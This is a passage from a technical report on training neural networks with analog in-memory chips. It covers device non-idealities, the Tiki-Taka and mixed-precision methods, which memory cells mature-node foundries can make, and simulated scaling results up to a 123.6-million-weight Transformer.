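With an exponent $\nu$ of 0.05, for example, a cell would lose about 29% of its conductance as the time since the pulse grew a thousandfold. Each new pulse restarts the drift. The readings also fluctuate between pulses, so two multiplications with the same input give slightly different answers.

Cells also wear out with repeated pulses. The overlapping-pulse method sends a separate set of pulses for every example, which in a language model means every token. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues used batches of 491,520 tokens in their largest simulations. Updating in the array would take one set of pulses for each of those tokens, while a digital processor could add up the changes for the whole batch and write them once.

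The converters also add errors. A converter divides a fixed range into equal intervals, rounds each signal to the nearest level and clips anything outside the range. Suppose the ADC covers outputs from −12 to 12. With nine bits, its levels are about 0.05 apart, close enough to distinguish the example's outputs of 0.6 and 0.5. With four bits, they are about 1.7 apart, and both outputs become zero. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues found that coarse ADCs did more harm than coarse DACs, particularly in the forward pass. Their chip design divides each input vector by its largest entry before conversion, to use the DAC's full range, then multiplies the result by that entry. If an output still exceeds the ADC's range, the chip halves the input and repeats the multiplication, which takes more time.

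### How unequal steps pull a weight off target

Unequal steps have probably shaped the training methods more than any of the other faults. As many cells approach the top of their range, they respond less to upward pulses and more to downward ones. In a simple model where the weight $w$ lies between −1 and 1 and the basic step is 0.01, an upward pulse adds $0.01(1 - w)$ and a downward pulse subtracts $0.01(1 + w)$. The two steps are the same size only at $w = 0$, the cell's symmetry point.

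If the example's weight of 0.4 is already the best value, the average gradient is zero, but individual training examples still push the weight up and down. An upward pulse moves it from 0.4 to 0.406, and the next downward pulse takes it to about 0.392. The two pulses should have cancelled, but the weight has lost about 0.008. After 34 such pairs, it has fallen to 0.20.

As the weight falls below its target, the error grows and training sends a larger share of upward pulses, which stops the weight before it reaches zero. Suppose that this share rises by 10 percentage points for every 0.1 the weight is below its target. A cell with these steps settles when the share of upward pulses is $(1 + w)/2$. Both conditions hold at $w \approx 0.27$, a third below the target.

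Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, derived the general rule. If $\Delta$ is the change that training should make, and $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the cell's relative responses to upward and downward pulses, the actual update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \Delta \cdot \frac{q_+(w) + q_-(w)}{2} - |\Delta| \cdot \frac{q_-(w) - q_+(w)}{2}$$

For the simple cell above, this becomes $w \leftarrow w + \Delta - |\Delta| w$. The last term pulls the weight toward zero whether the intended change is up or down. This resembles weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights to prevent overfitting, but nobody can choose its strength. A smaller learning rate does not help, because it reduces the useful change and the pull in the same proportion. In Gokmen and Haensch's simulation with strongly unequal steps, the error on handwritten digits rose from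 2% to about 15%.

In *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to cells whose response curves are not straight lines. They found the same effect, which acts as a hidden penalty added to the quantity that training is meant to minimise. A cell with equal steps in both directions avoids it, even if the steps shrink near the ends of the range.

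### Tiki-Taka and its successors

Gokmen and Haensch's remedy, which they called Tiki-Taka, uses the pull toward the symmetry point to help training. It gives each layer two arrays. A fast array $A$ collects recent gradients, and a slow array $C$ holds most or all of the weight that the network uses. Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the forward pass with the combined weights $\gamma A + C$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed mixing factor.
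2. Run the backward pass with the same weights.
3. Send the overlapping pulses to $A$ only.
4. After a set number of examples, read one line of $A$, meaning the cells that share an input.
5. Add a small multiple of those values to the same line of $C$, then move on to the next line the next time.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero simplifies the example because the network then uses only $C$. If $C$ is 0.3 and the target is 0.4, 60% of the pulses to $A$ are upward, and the cell in $A$ settles at 0.2. This is far from an accurate gradient, but it has the right sign, so the chip raises $C$. Once $C$ reaches 0.4, upward and downward pulses balance, the cell in $A$ decays to zero and the transfers stop. The pull that moved the weight to 0.27 now clears out gradients that are no longer useful. $C$ also has unequal steps, but it receives far fewer pulses.

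In the same digit simulation, Tiki-Taka brought the error back to about 2%. *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022) explains the method by analogy with mechanics, with the two arrays together minimising a total energy. The paper also uses the analogy to design a version that needs half the hardware.

Tiki-Taka depends on $A$ reading zero when it rests at its symmetry point, and that point differs from cell to cell. Before training, the chip therefore sends alternating upward and downward pulses until every cell has settled, then copies the resulting conductances into the reference array. If the copy is off by 0.1, so that a resting cell reads 0.1, the chip keeps raising $C$ past the target until the opposing gradient cancels the false reading, which happens at 0.45 in the example. When Wu, Xiao and colleagues shifted the symmetry point far enough in simulation,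 Tiki-Taka did worse than plain in-array training.

Later versions address this weakness. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023) starts from a second version of Tiki-Taka that adds a digital store. The chip adds each reading from $A$ to a running total in that store, and sends a single pulse to the main array only when the total passes a threshold. This averages out much of the noise, and in earlier work it let a small language network train on cells with only 15 steps. But a constant error in the reference still builds up in the total.

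Their first improvement is chopping, a technique from amplifier design. At intervals, the chip reverses the sign of the inputs before pulsing $A$, and reverses the sign of the readings to match. Suppose the true signal is 0.2 and the reference error is 0.1. Before the reversal, the reading is 0.3. Afterward, $A$ settles at −0.2 and the reading is −0.1, which becomes 0.1 when the chip restores the sign. The average of 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.2, so the reference error cancels.

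Chopping alone works poorly when the reference error is much larger than the signal, because the running total can pass the threshold before the next flip. A second method, AGAD, stores the value of $A$ just before each flip and measures later readings against it. AGAD doesn't need the reference array, but it needs one or two more digital stores with an entry for every weight. Rasch and colleagues showed that the digital work per update still grows only with the width of the array, since the chip handles one line at a time. But methods called fully in-memory can still need quite a lot of ordinary digital memory.

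### Several coarse cells for one weight

Tiki-Taka does not solve the problem of very coarse cells. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, point out that ReRAM, one of the easier types to manufacture, usually offers only about 16 levels per cell in practice. The original Tiki-Taka failed in their simulations with 20 or fewer. They instead build each weight from cells in several tiles:

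$$W = W^{(0)} + \gamma W^{(1)} + \gamma^2 W^{(2)} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a fraction that makes each tile count for less than the one before.

Suppose a cell can only hold −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and $\gamma$ is one quarter. For a weight of 0.4, the first tile holds 0.5, the closest available value, which leaves an error of 0.1. The second tile would need to hold −0.4 to correct this, but the closest it can hold is −0.5, which brings the total to 0.375. A third tile at 0.5 brings it to about 0.406. The error falls by a factor of four with each added tile, from 0.1 to 0.025 to about 0.006.

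The chip cannot simply round the correct weights in this way during training, because they aren't known yet. Instead, gradient pulses update the finest tile, which learns the error left by the other tiles while they stay fixed. Once its values have roughly settled, they give the direction in which to adjust the next coarser tile, and the process continues up to the coarsest tile. For the forward and backward passes, amplifiers scale each tile's output and add the results, so the chip doesn't need to assemble the full weight as a digital number.

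The method can be slow to converge. In the schedule behind Li and colleagues' convergence proof, the number of gradient updates per cycle of the coarsest tile grows roughly as $\gamma^{-2N}$, where $N$ is the number of extra tiles. The three-tile example needs about 256 updates per cycle. The proof also assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which real neural networks do not have. The simulations trained image classifiers with several million weights or more, but nobody had yet tried the method on a chip. Its main advantage is that it stores digital copies of only the current inputs and errors. The researchers estimate that an update takes under 96 nanoseconds regardless of the number of tiles, over 30 times faster than with mixed-precision training.

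### Mixed-precision training

In mixed-precision training, the crossbar does the forward and backward products, and a digital processor computes the weight gradient by summing $\delta x^{T}$ over the batch, then works out how much each weight should change. Nandakumar and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way with 397,520 phase-change cells. The chip stored and changed the weights, but a computer did the multiplications using conductances read from the chip.

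Most of the changes are too small to write, since a cell cannot move by less than a step. The processor therefore keeps a remainder for every weight and sends pulses only when the remainder exceeds one step. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues give the procedure as three equations. Let $H_k$ be the remainder before update $k$, $\Delta W_k$ the desired change, $\Delta g$ the conductance change from one pulse, and $s$ the scale that converts conductance into weight:

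$$H_{k+\frac{1}{2}} = H_k + \Delta W_k$$

$$N_k = \text{trunc}\left(\frac{H_{k+\frac{1}{2}}}{s\,\Delta g}\right)$$

$$H_{k+1} = H_{k+\frac{1}{2}} - s\,N_k\,\Delta g$$

The first equation adds the new change to the remainder. The second counts the whole steps in the total, rounding toward zero, to give the number of pulses $N_k$, whose sign gives the direction. The third subtracts those steps from the remainder.

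In the running example, a step $s\,\Delta g$ equals 0.01. If three updates in a row are each +0.004, the remainder grows to 0.004, then 0.008, then 0.012. The chip then sends one upward pulse and keeps a remainder of 0.002. If the updates had alternated between +0.004 and −0.004, the chip would have sent no pulses, so unequal steps would not have affected the weight.

The pulses are open-loop, meaning the chip does not check their effect. Because its steps are unequal, a weight at 0.4 rises by only 0.006 after an upward pulse, but the processor still subtracts 0.01 from the remainder. The next forward pass uses the weight's actual value, so if the 0.004 shortfall matters, it shows up in later gradients and can still be corrected. Checking and correcting each write would be more accurate but take more time and energy.

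Wu, Gokmen and colleagues argue that larger models need a digital weight gradient because most of the contributions to it cancel out. If two examples contribute +10.0 and −9.9, only 0.1 is left, and a small error in either number can be larger than that. They measure this by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the size of their total, which gives 199 here. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the average was well above 1 in every kind of weight matrix they examined. They also found that in an ordinary digital version of the model, cutting weights or activations to 8 bits did almost no harm, but cutting gradients to 8 bits ruined training.

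Pulses that should cancel are an even bigger problem for a cell with unequal steps. Suppose the weight at 0.4 receives 100 upward and 99 downward pulses, alternating. It should rise one step, to 0.41, but in the simple cell described earlier it ends up near 0.06. If a processor sums the pulses first, it sends only one upward pulse, and the weight rises to 0.406.

Fewer writes also mean less wear. Nandakumar and colleagues reported over a thousand times fewer updates than if every weight had changed after every image. A digital gradient also allows standard optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust each weight's step size using running averages of past gradients. Overlapping pulses largely limit designers to simpler rules.

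However, mixed-precision training needs much more digital hardware than the other methods. Computing the weight gradient takes about a third of the arithmetic in a training run, and a digital processor has to do all of it. With AdamW, the system must also store three digital numbers for every weight: the remainder and two running averages.

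## Which analog training chips ordinary foundries can make

The memory cell mainly determines whether an ordinary foundry can make an analog training chip. The converters and digital circuits around the array are standard parts that foundries have made at mature nodes for decades. The cells vary much more, and most of those that look best for training are hard to buy.

A foundry first makes a chip's transistors in the silicon, which fixes the process node, and then stacks layers of metal wiring on top, numbered from metal 1 upwards. Most analog memory cells sit between or above these metal layers. A factory can add them by depositing and patterning a few extra films, without changing the transistors underneath.

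### Cells made only of transistors and capacitors

Any CMOS foundry can make the capacitor cell. In a common design, one transistor adds charge to a capacitor, a second removes it, and a third passes a current that depends on the stored charge. The cell has about 400 steps across its range. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 test array whose builders reported record symmetry between upward and downward steps. On those two measures, the cell is one of the better ones for training.

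The drawbacks of storing weights on capacitors are size and leakage. If each weight needs a 10-femtofarad capacitor and the process fits 2 femtofarads into a square micrometre, the capacitors for a billion weights would cover 5,000 mm². That is almost six times the area of the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Such a capacitor loses 0.1 volts every millisecond if it leaks one picoamp. At the 80 nanoseconds per multiplication that Gokmen and Vlasov estimated, a batch of 491,520 tokens would take about 39 milliseconds to pass through an array, and the stored weight would be lost well before the batch finished. Larger capacitors slow the loss but take up more area. Updating the cell after every token would also help, because training would keep correcting the drift, but the advantages of a digital gradient would be lost.

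Some designs add phase-change cells to hold each weight permanently. The capacitor collects small updates, and the chip periodically copies the total into the phase-change cells. Li and colleagues object that each copy takes about 20 attempts at writing and checking, and that the phase-change cells still limit the final precision. These designs also need a foundry that can add phase-change memory.

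*Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging* describes a circuit that Vohra and colleagues built using only ordinary CMOS transistors. It learned to classify patterns by strengthening or weakening connections according to the timing of pulses. This method does not use the backward pass that training a large language model requires.

### Memory that foundries already sell

Many chips need memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, usually to hold program code. Foundries sell this as embedded memory, and for a long time it was nearly always flash. A flash cell stores charge on an insulated gate inside a transistor, so the foundry has to change how it makes the transistors. The review *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains that this becomes difficult below 28 nm, where foundries use different gate materials. TSMC offers flash at 55 nm, and it told a trade reporter that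 flash gets too expensive to shrink (Clarke, in *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM, taking MRAM on to 16nm*).

Flash therefore suits old production lines, but it is much better for storing fixed weights than for training. Each write takes a high voltage that damages the cell's insulation, and a cell typically survives between ten thousand and a hundred thousand writes.

Resistive memory (ReRAM) is the main replacement. Its cell is a thin oxide film between two metal electrodes, and the foundry can build it entirely within the chip's wiring layers. Before first use, each cell needs a higher "forming" voltage to create a conducting path through the oxide. The cells in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025), built at IBM, needed about 3.2 volts. The transistor beside the cell must withstand that voltage, which is several times what modern logic runs on. Mature processes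 routinely offer such transistors, so an old node is hardly a disadvantage for the cell itself.

At least four merchant foundries sell embedded ReRAM or are preparing to. The dates below come from TSMC's 2022 annual report, Mertens's *GlobalFoundries announced that its 22FDX+ with RRAM technology is now available* (2025), Lu's *US foundry SkyWater boosts presence in edge computing with qualified ReRAM IP*, and a press release that TechPowerUp carried.

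| Foundry | Process | Status of embedded ReRAM |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 28 nm and 22 nm | Several customers began volume production in 2022 |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 22 nm | Preliminary design kit in August 2025, volume production planned for 2026 |
| SkyWater (US) | 130 nm | On offer since March 2023, later qualified for industrial temperatures |
| DB HiTek (South Korea) | 130 nm | Design for a test chip sent to manufacturing after an October 2023 agreement, with qualification to follow |

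TSMC has also developed ReRAM at 40 nm with a partner. The 22 nm processes of TSMC and GlobalFoundries are slightly newer than a strictly defined mature node, but they use planar transistors. Intel's 22 nm process uses FinFETs, so you can't tell from the number alone which side of the US line a process falls on.

TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) also lists Samsung, UMC, Fujitsu, Sony and Renesas as having commercial ReRAM or magnetic memory (MRAM) at around 20 nm. MRAM is little use for analog weights because, as Li and colleagues note, a cell usually has only two stable states. The roadmap covers phase-change memory too, but the commercial products it highlights are all MRAM or ReRAM, so a designer who wants phase-change cells probably has fewer merchant foundries to choose from.

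Commercial ReRAM arrays are small. TechInsights' *TSMC’s Embedded Resistive Random-access Memory (eReRAM) Technology* covers two products, a Nordic Semiconductor wireless chip with 12 megabits of ReRAM and an STMicroelectronics chip with 256 kilobits. The Nordic chip would store about six million weights if every ReRAM cell could hold an analog value and each weight took two cells.

Companies have made far denser ReRAM. The RRAM review lists a 32-gigabit array that Sandisk and Toshiba made at 24 nm in 2013, and a 16-gigabit one that Micron and Sony made at 27 nm a year later. Both came from memory or electronics companies and were meant to store digital data. Still, they suggest that today's embedded arrays are small more because of what customers need than because of a physical limit.

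### Why memory on sale may still train badly

A foundry qualifies embedded memory for storing bits by checking that a circuit can tell its two states apart over years and across temperatures. A cell can pass these tests and still lack the small, even steps or the endurance that training needs.

Falcone and colleagues measured both abilities in the same cells. When they checked and corrected the conductance after every pulse, they could set more than 32 distinct levels. With the unchecked pulses that fast training uses, the cells averaged only 22 steps, ranging from 16 to 33. The typical random variation in a step was 90% of the step's size. These cells also had an extra layer of conductive oxide to make switching more gradual. The standard hafnium-oxide cell in the earlier table of simulator settings has four steps, and commercial cells may well be closer to four, because customers storing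 program code want abrupt switching.

Checking every write takes too long for training. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* describes NeuRRAM, a 2022 chip with 48 cores of 65,536 cells each. Setting a cell's conductance took 8.5 pulses on average, and the chip's designers estimated that a fully integrated version would take 56 microseconds per cell. Writing all 3.1 million cells one after another would take about three minutes, which is fast enough to load a trained model once but too slow to update it millions of times. Writing many cells in parallel would help, but it would require more converters and chip area.

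Falcone and colleagues' cells needed about 11 pulses to get within 2% of a target, and 89 to get within 0.2%.

Wear is harder to judge. A training run on ten trillion tokens, in batches of 491,520, has about 20 million updates. Mixed-precision training skips most writes, but a cell that changed in one update out of twenty would still receive a million pulses. TSMC qualified its 16 nm MRAM, a type of memory known for its durability, for one million cycles. Small training pulses probably do less damage than switching a cell fully on or off, so a direct comparison may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues report that the original mixed-precision work avoided updating inside the array because of concerns about wear.

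Embedded ReRAM is therefore ready for chips that only run trained models. For training, either the foundry has to change its manufacturing process or the chip has to use mixed-precision training, which needs fewer writes.

### Cells that need new materials

Electrochemical memory (ECRAM) has by far the most steps of any cell in the earlier table, but Li and colleagues single it out as lacking an established manufacturing process. Each cell has three terminals, which complicates the layout, and they also cite unstable materials and poor compatibility with CMOS. The compatibility objection is too broad, since IBM researchers described a CMOS-compatible metal-oxide version in 2019. But besides materials that can safely go on a CMOS wafer, a foundry needs a process that gives the same result across millions of cells, and none of the foundry offerings above includes such a process for ECRAM.

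Customers cannot order ECRAM, which weakens the argument for analog training. Wu and colleagues' simulations, which trained the largest language models of any analog training work covered here, used settings measured on ECRAM. The most encouraging evidence about scale therefore doesn't necessarily apply to ReRAM, which customers can order.

Ferroelectric cells, which store a value in the alignment of electric charges within a crystal, may be closer to what ordinary foundries can make. Some contain hafnium oxide, which foundries already use to insulate transistor gates at 28 nm. The foundry would still have to produce the right crystal form and get it to switch gradually.

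New candidates keep appearing. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) models a cell based on a ruthenium compound with 14-bit precision, or about 16,000 levels. In a simulation using this cell model, a network of 640 weights learned to recognise shrunken images of handwritten digits with 95% accuracy after 15 passes through the data. No foundry is close to offering ruthenium compounds of this kind.

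A designer can also have the cell added outside the foundry. For NeuRRAM, a foundry made the 130 nm transistors and the first four metal layers, and a laboratory then added the ReRAM and the rest of the wiring. Falcone and colleagues started from a finished 130 nm die, 6 mm on each side, and built their cells above its eighth metal layer. *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy* describes a recipe for adding ReRAM to many kinds of CMOS chip.

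In these cases, the foundry ships what looks like an ordinary mature-node chip, and a second site turns it into an analog one. This could matter a lot for monitoring foundries. So far the route has been used for prototypes. Falcone and colleagues made an array of 32 cells and connected them with gold, a metal that chip factories normally keep away from their transistors. High-volume production would require a second factory with good control over thin films, but not leading-edge lithography.

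### Chips that train and chips that run trained models

For an inference chip, a digital computer calculates the weights beforehand, and the chip's owner writes them into the array, ideally once. The cells need to hold their values for years, but slow writing does little harm. A training chip changes its weights repeatedly during training, so retention matters less, and the size and evenness of each change matter much more.

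Most of the well-known analog chips are inference chips:

| Chip | Node and manufacture | Cells | Did it train on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten-oxide array | 180 nm | 5,832 resistive | Yes, very small networks |
| NeuRRAM (2022) | 130 nm foundry process, memory added in a laboratory | 3.1 million resistive, two per weight | No, software did the training |
| Tsinghua learning chip (2023) | 28 nm, according to a commentary | 158,800 resistive, two per weight | Partly, the last 1,000 weights |
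| IBM 64-core chip (2023) | 14 nm, IBM | About 16 million phase-change | No |
| IBM training cells (2025) | 130 nm foundry process, memory added afterwards | 32 resistive | No, only in simulation |
| Peking University solver (2025) | 40 nm commercial platform | 1 million resistive, plus an 8 × 8 array | No, it solves equations |

*Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* includes the tungsten-oxide array in a list of prototypes. The array had its converters and write circuits on the chip and learned to recognise Greek letters, among other tasks.

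The Tsinghua chip is the most complete learning chip of the group. *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way for small devices to adapt to their owners and surroundings. The chip simplifies training by using only the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors to determine which way to move each weight, and it does not check the result of each write.

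*A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* (Zhang, Chu and Li, 2024) describes a chip that learns only the 1,000 weights of its network's last layer. A digital computer trains the 78,400 weights of the first layer and loads them onto the chip. In one test, a toy car that had learned to follow a light in dark scenes adjusted its last layer to cope with bright ones. In another, accuracy on new handwritten digits rose from 8.4%, no better than guessing, to 92.3% (*Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*). The chip does learn in analog hardware, but most of the network's weights were trained digitally.

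Two other experiments came closer to the methods that larger models would need. The mixed-precision experiment by Nandakumar and colleagues updated more cells than any learning chip in the table, but a computer did the multiplications. Falcone and colleagues also cite a 2022 array that ran the second version of Tiki-Taka in hardware on small tasks. Its makers described it as compatible with 14 nm CMOS. Each cell had six transistors, which take up a lot of space.

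IBM's 64-core chip is the largest in the table and the least relevant to mature foundries. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes it as a chip for inference. The chip also uses a 14 nm FinFET process, so a foundry making it would need the kind of production line that US rules already treat as advanced.

Descriptions of these chips often blur the distinction between training and inference. Falcone and colleagues class NeuRRAM as inference-only, which better describes what the chip did than the account in *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, a review that credits it with supporting both. NeuRRAM can multiply in both directions, as the backward pass requires, but its designers trained the networks in software, and their fine-tuning method deliberately avoided rewriting cells. They put one layer on the chip, measured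 its outputs, and had the software adjust the remaining layers.

Press coverage of the Peking University solver was even less accurate. Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) compares the chip to the H100. The chip solves systems of equations, which is useful for wireless signals and some unusual training methods, and its largest demonstration inverted a 16 × 16 matrix. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compares the solver's projected speeds with a single core of the H100, which has more than 14,000. A solver a thousand times faster than one core would still be much slower than the whole GPU, so the headline is wrong. Comparing the solver with one core is reasonable because the circuit is so small, and a chip could hold many such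 circuits.

In July 2026 another Peking University team announced a phase-change chip that runs neural dynamical systems, which combine neural networks with equations for how something changes over time. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) emphasises the chip's response time of under 10 milliseconds. A fast response is useful for medical imaging or controlling a robot, but it doesn't show that a chip can train.

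### Yield, variation and time to production

Published yields for individual cells are encouraging. NeuRRAM's designers could set 99% of cells within their target range. Zhang, Chu and Li report a success rate of at least 99.69% at each of 32 levels for the type of cell in the Tsinghua chip. Zuo and colleagues set all 400 cells they tested to eight levels, and Falcone and colleagues found that all 32 of their cells formed correctly.

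The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from small samples. If none of 400 cells fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, and with 32 cells it could be 9%. Even NeuRRAM's 1% failure rate would leave about 31,000 bad cells on that chip. Training can compensate for some of them, since the other weights adapt. There has been no production run of analog training chips, so nobody has published what share of the chips from one would work.

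Conductances also shift after writing. In NeuRRAM, where they ranged up to 40 microsiemens, they spread by about 2.8 microsiemens, mostly within the first second. Repeating the programming three times cut the spread to about 2 microsiemens. NeuRRAM's designers let the cells settle for at least 30 minutes before measuring accuracy. An inference chip can wait that long, but a training chip has to use its new weights almost immediately.

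TSMC's experience gives a rough idea of how long these chips might take to reach production. The RRAM review lists a one-megabit array that TSMC showed at 28 nm in 2014, eight years before its customers began volume production at that node. At 22 nm, TSMC showed a 13.5-megabit array and completed reliability tests in 2020, and volume production followed only two years later. Research chips take longer. Tsinghua University said in 2023 that its learning chip had taken about 11 years of work and was still in the laboratory phase.

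A company with a working design for a training chip, based on ReRAM that a foundry already sells, could plausibly reach volume production in two or three years. If the foundry had to develop a new cell first, eight to ten years would be a better guess, although AI-assisted research might shorten that. The faster route requires a design that can train useful models with existing ReRAM, but the chips built so far have trained a few thousand weights on their own.

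## How well analog training works as models grow

The largest network trained on real analog memory cells has about 205,000 weights and dates from 2018, while the largest trained in simulation has 123.6 million and dates from September 2026. Nearly all the recent progress has been in simulation, so the case for analog training depends heavily on whether a foundry could make cells like the simulated ones.

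### Training on real cells

Chips that carry out training themselves provide the most realistic evidence, but they are tiny. Tsinghua University's 2023 chip, among the most complete, has 1,000 trained weights. In other experiments, physical cells hold the weights while a computer or laboratory instruments handle part of the work, such as calculating gradients or controlling the pulses. Wu and colleagues list 11 experiments on physical cells in which the analog hardware held all of a network's weight matrices.

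Accuracy in these experiments has improved a lot. In 2015, Burr and colleagues trained a network with 165,000 weights, stored in phase-change cells, to recognise handwritten digits, and it got 82.9% right. In 2020, the mixed-precision experiment by Nandakumar and colleagues reached 97.7% with 199,000 weights, within 0.6 percentage points of the same network in software.

The size record for physical analog training experiments still dates from 2018, when Ambrogio and colleagues matched software accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The five physical experiments since 2021 on Wu and colleagues' list have between 9 and 8,200 weights. This is probably partly because researchers moved on to new kinds of cell, which can be tested on a small array. One group trained 60 weights on a real electrochemical array to classify mushrooms, but used a simulation for a 13-million-weight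 image classifier in the same paper.

*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* applies the phrase "hardware in the loop" to the 640-weight digit classifier described earlier, which can mislead because the training ran in a simulator fitted to measured cells. The classifier scored 95.3%, against about 96.1% for a digital version.

Some recent work applies analog circuits to other parts of training. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) lists a December 2025 paper on the "first demonstration of second-order training" with analog matrix circuits. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope to choose each step, which requires solving large systems of equations. In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix unveiled the AX100, a commercial chip based on the Peking University equation solver. According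 to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), mature production lines can make the chip, and in company tests on two AI models it cut the computation needed to update parameters by 92% and 56%. Those savings apply only to the update, and other hardware would still have to do the forward and backward passes. If updates were a tenth of a run's total computation, a 92% cut would save about 9% of the total.

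*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) is part of research on training without a backward pass, so that an array only has to compute in one direction. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small classifiers.

### Simulated training with coarse cells

Li and colleagues tested their multi-tile method, which builds each weight from several coarse cells, on cells about as coarse as those in commercial ReRAM. They simulated training ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 21 million weights, on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would score 1%.

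| Training method | 4 levels per cell | 16 levels per cell | 80 levels per cell, more of the network analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka | 9.8% | 26.7% | 1.3% |
| Tiki-Taka, second version | 11.3% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Multi-tile (7 or 8 tiles) | 69.6% | 72.2% | 50.8% |
| Mixed precision | 70.3% | 73.2% | 58.1% |

With 4 or 16 levels, the multi-tile method comes within about a point of mixed precision without needing a digital weight gradient. Li and colleagues give no fully digital score, but digital versions of this network usually reach the high 70s.

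The last column is more worrying. In the first two columns, only the final classifier and the last two of the network's four main groups of layers were analog. For the last column, Li and colleagues made one more group analog, which holds only about 5% of the network's weights. Every method lost at least 15 points compared with the 16-level test, even though the cells were finer. Other settings may also have differed, but Li and colleagues believe errors accumulate from layer to layer and that this is a general problem for larger models. Most of their runs also assumed nearly perfect converters.

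Their one language model, with 10.65 million weights, did poorly at predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Using four tiles of four-level cells and imperfect converters, it reached a loss of 2.60, compared with 2.61 for the second version of Tiki-Taka and 2.72 for mixed precision. A loss of 2.60 is equivalent to guessing among about 13 equally likely characters ($e^{2.60}$). A simple table that predicts each character from the one before it does slightly better, at roughly 2.5. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the same text, a digital model with about 220,000 weights reached 1.84.

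### The 123.6-million-weight Transformer

Wu and colleagues had much better results with language, using mixed-precision training and much better cells. They trained five Transformers from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They used about 20 tokens per weight, following the "Chinchilla" rule that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind derived in 2022 for getting the most from a given amount of compute. The largest model processed about 2.5 billion tokens in 5,028 updates. The simulator modeled 16-bit DACs, 9-bit ADCs, and cells with settings fitted to measurements of lithium ECRAM.

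The losses for the three smallest models show how far the method has come and how much of a gap remains:

| Model size | Digital training | Wu and colleagues' analog method | 2020 mixed-precision method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 6.35 | 6.61 | 10.77 |
| 16.0 million | 5.30 | 5.62 | 10.85 |
| 29.9 million | 4.55 | 4.87 | 10.83 |

The 2020 method learned almost nothing. Its losses are close to 10.82, the loss from guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

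Across all five sizes, loss fell roughly as

$$L_{\text{analog}} \propto N^{-0.231}, \qquad L_{\text{digital}} \propto N^{-0.238}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. Doubling the model therefore cut the loss by 14.8% with analog training and 15.2% with digital. The analog models did worse at every size. Interpolating between the digital results, the 29.9-million-weight analog model did about as well as a digital one with 23 million. Because the amount of data grows with the model, that digital model would need only about 60% as much arithmetic.

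Wu and colleagues also gave the models 22 multiple-choice and classification tests. The analog and digital models scored about the same, but even the digital ones barely improved with size, so the tests were probably too hard for these models to show a difference.

### What made the difference

The improvement over the 2020 method came from several changes that worked well only together. Wide layers need small weights to keep their outputs in a sensible range, but the cells cannot represent those weights accurately if their conductances are tightly bunched. Wu and colleagues spread the conductances across the cell's range and used a scale factor to keep the weights small. They also made the optimiser calculate in units of weight instead of conductance, and matched the converters' ranges to the signals.

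On the Shakespeare task, an eight-layer model trained on an analog system with the AdamW optimiser, but with neither of the first two changes, reached a loss of 2.29. Changing only the starting weights or only the optimiser's units brought it to 2.22. Changing both brought it to 1.89, close to the digital model's 1.84. With perfect converters and noiseless reading as well, the loss fell to 1.85, so most of the remaining gap in this small model came from getting signals in and out of the array.

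The type of cell mattered far more. The same eight-layer model gave these results with different simulated cells:

| Cell | Loss | Equivalent number of equally likely characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (digital) | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| Lithium ECRAM | 1.86 | 6.4 |
| Capacitor | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| Metal-oxide ECRAM | 1.88 | 6.5 |
| ReRAM array, optimised material | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| ReRAM array, standard hafnium oxide | 2.27 | 9.7 |
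| Phase-change memory | 2.79 | 16.3 |

As the model grew from two layers to eight, the gap between lithium ECRAM and digital shrank from 0.09 to 0.02, while the gap for standard hafnium-oxide ReRAM grew from 0.25 to 0.43. The scaling results from the large ECRAM models therefore probably don't apply to the ReRAM that foundries sell. The capacitor result is more encouraging, because any CMOS foundry can make that cell, but the settings Wu and colleagues list for it omit leakage, its main weakness.

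The choice of optimiser can shrink the gap further. With Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, the ECRAM-like analog model beat its digital counterpart at all four depths tested, possibly because analog noise reduced overfitting on this small text. Digital training did best with another optimiser, Muon, reaching 1.73 at eight layers, against 1.78 for the best analog result.

### Why low-precision gradients fail

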